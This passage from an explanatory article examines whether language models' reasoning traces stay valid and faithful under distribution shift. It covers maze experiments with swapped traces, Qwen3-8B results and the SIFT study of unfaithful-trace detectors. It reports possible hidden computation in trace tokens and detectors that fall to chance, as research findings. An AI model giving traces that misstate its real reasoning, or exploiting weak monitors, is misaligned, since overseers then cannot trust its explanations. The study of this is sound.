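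Trace length was a poor guide to difficulty under shift. On familiar mazes, the tree-maze model wrote longer traces for problems that needed longer A* searches (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the rankings match exactly). On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. A long trace on an unfamiliar problem therefore doesn't show that the problem is hard or that the model has been thorough.

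#### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces. Each training example contained a maze, the A* trace for a different maze, and the correct path for the first maze. These models learned to write irrelevant searches, so none of their traces were valid.

| Training and test | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes → same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
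| Tree mazes → caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls → same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls → caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on tree mazes without traces reached only 10.0% on the same kind of maze. Irrelevant traces therefore brought a large improvement, and on caves they worked better than correct ones. It is unclear why they helped. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, but their model had never trained with dots. These models did train with irrelevant traces, so they could learn to use the extra tokens for computation that isn't visible in the text.

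The results for a pretrained model were different. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 tree mazes, with the A* traces written as sentences:

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Valid among correct answers (correct-trace model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of tree maze | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Tree mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% | 100.0% |
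| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 6.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but here swapped traces never did better than correct ones and barely improved on direct answering. On the mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the trace was valid every time the answer was correct, so the steps transferred to this shift and a reader could have relied on them.

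On the caves, the traces became unreliable faster than the answers did. Accuracy fell to about half, but only a third of the correct answers had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes in pretraining, which could explain how it still found many paths when it no longer carried out the search properly.

### Detecting unfaithful traces after a shift

For ordinary text, researchers have built automatic detectors that classify traces as faithful or unfaithful. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors still work when the subject, the model or the language changes. They used 14,996 traces from eight groups of models and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random trace of one kind above a random trace of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

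Every existing detector's score fell by at least 0.15 under such shifts. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the language changed, which made it useless. Mohammad and colleagues also compared verdicts on pairs of traces that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. They found that over 80% of the disagreement came from random variation between runs and would have occurred without any shift.

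They conclude that random variation is the main barrier to reliable detection. That holds for the stability of verdicts, but the drop in AUROC is a separate problem. Averaging several runs makes verdicts steadier and did almost as well as the new detector they designed to resist shifts. But a detector that performs at chance in a new language would be uninformative even if it gave the same verdict every time. The new detector also abstained on 51% of traces.

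The study shows that detectors get worse under shift, but not whether the traces themselves become less faithful. The maze experiments compare traces on both sides of a known shift, but they measure the traces' validity rather than their faithfulness. To measure faithfulness across a shift, researchers could corrupt single steps in the traces of a model with known training data and compare how often the answer changes on familiar problems and on new ones of equal difficulty.

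### What a reader can check

A reader can check whether the steps are valid without access to the training data or the inside of the model. Calculators and programs can check arithmetic and code, but each step must also follow from the question. In the earlier problem about kiwis, 190 − 5 = 185 is correct arithmetic, but the small kiwis should not have been subtracted. On an unfamiliar problem, the plan deserves at least as much attention as the calculations, because a model may carry out familiar operations correctly but in the wrong order or for the wrong reason.

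The answer should also agree with the steps. If a trace for 7 × 26 ends with 140 + 42 = 182 and the model then answers 188, the trace doesn't account for the answer. Such mismatches aren't rare under shift; across all five kinds of maze, about 8% of the tree-maze model's responses contained a search with no illegal operations but gave a different path as the answer. Even when the steps and answer agree, the model may not have used the steps, but a complete and valid derivation still supports the answer.

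Users who can edit the trace can also change 42 to 48 and let the model continue. If it answers 188, the answer depends on that step. But many products show only a summary of the reasoning, and checking a summary gives weaker evidence about the trace itself.

A reader can also reword the question without changing its logic, for example by asking for the number of pencils in 26 boxes of seven. The answer and the intermediate results should stay the same. Released models often sample tokens at random, so it helps to run each wording several times. If the original wording produces 182 in nine of ten runs and the new wording does so in only five, the model's success probably depends on the wording. Stable answers can still be wrong, as DataAlchemy's regular failures showed.
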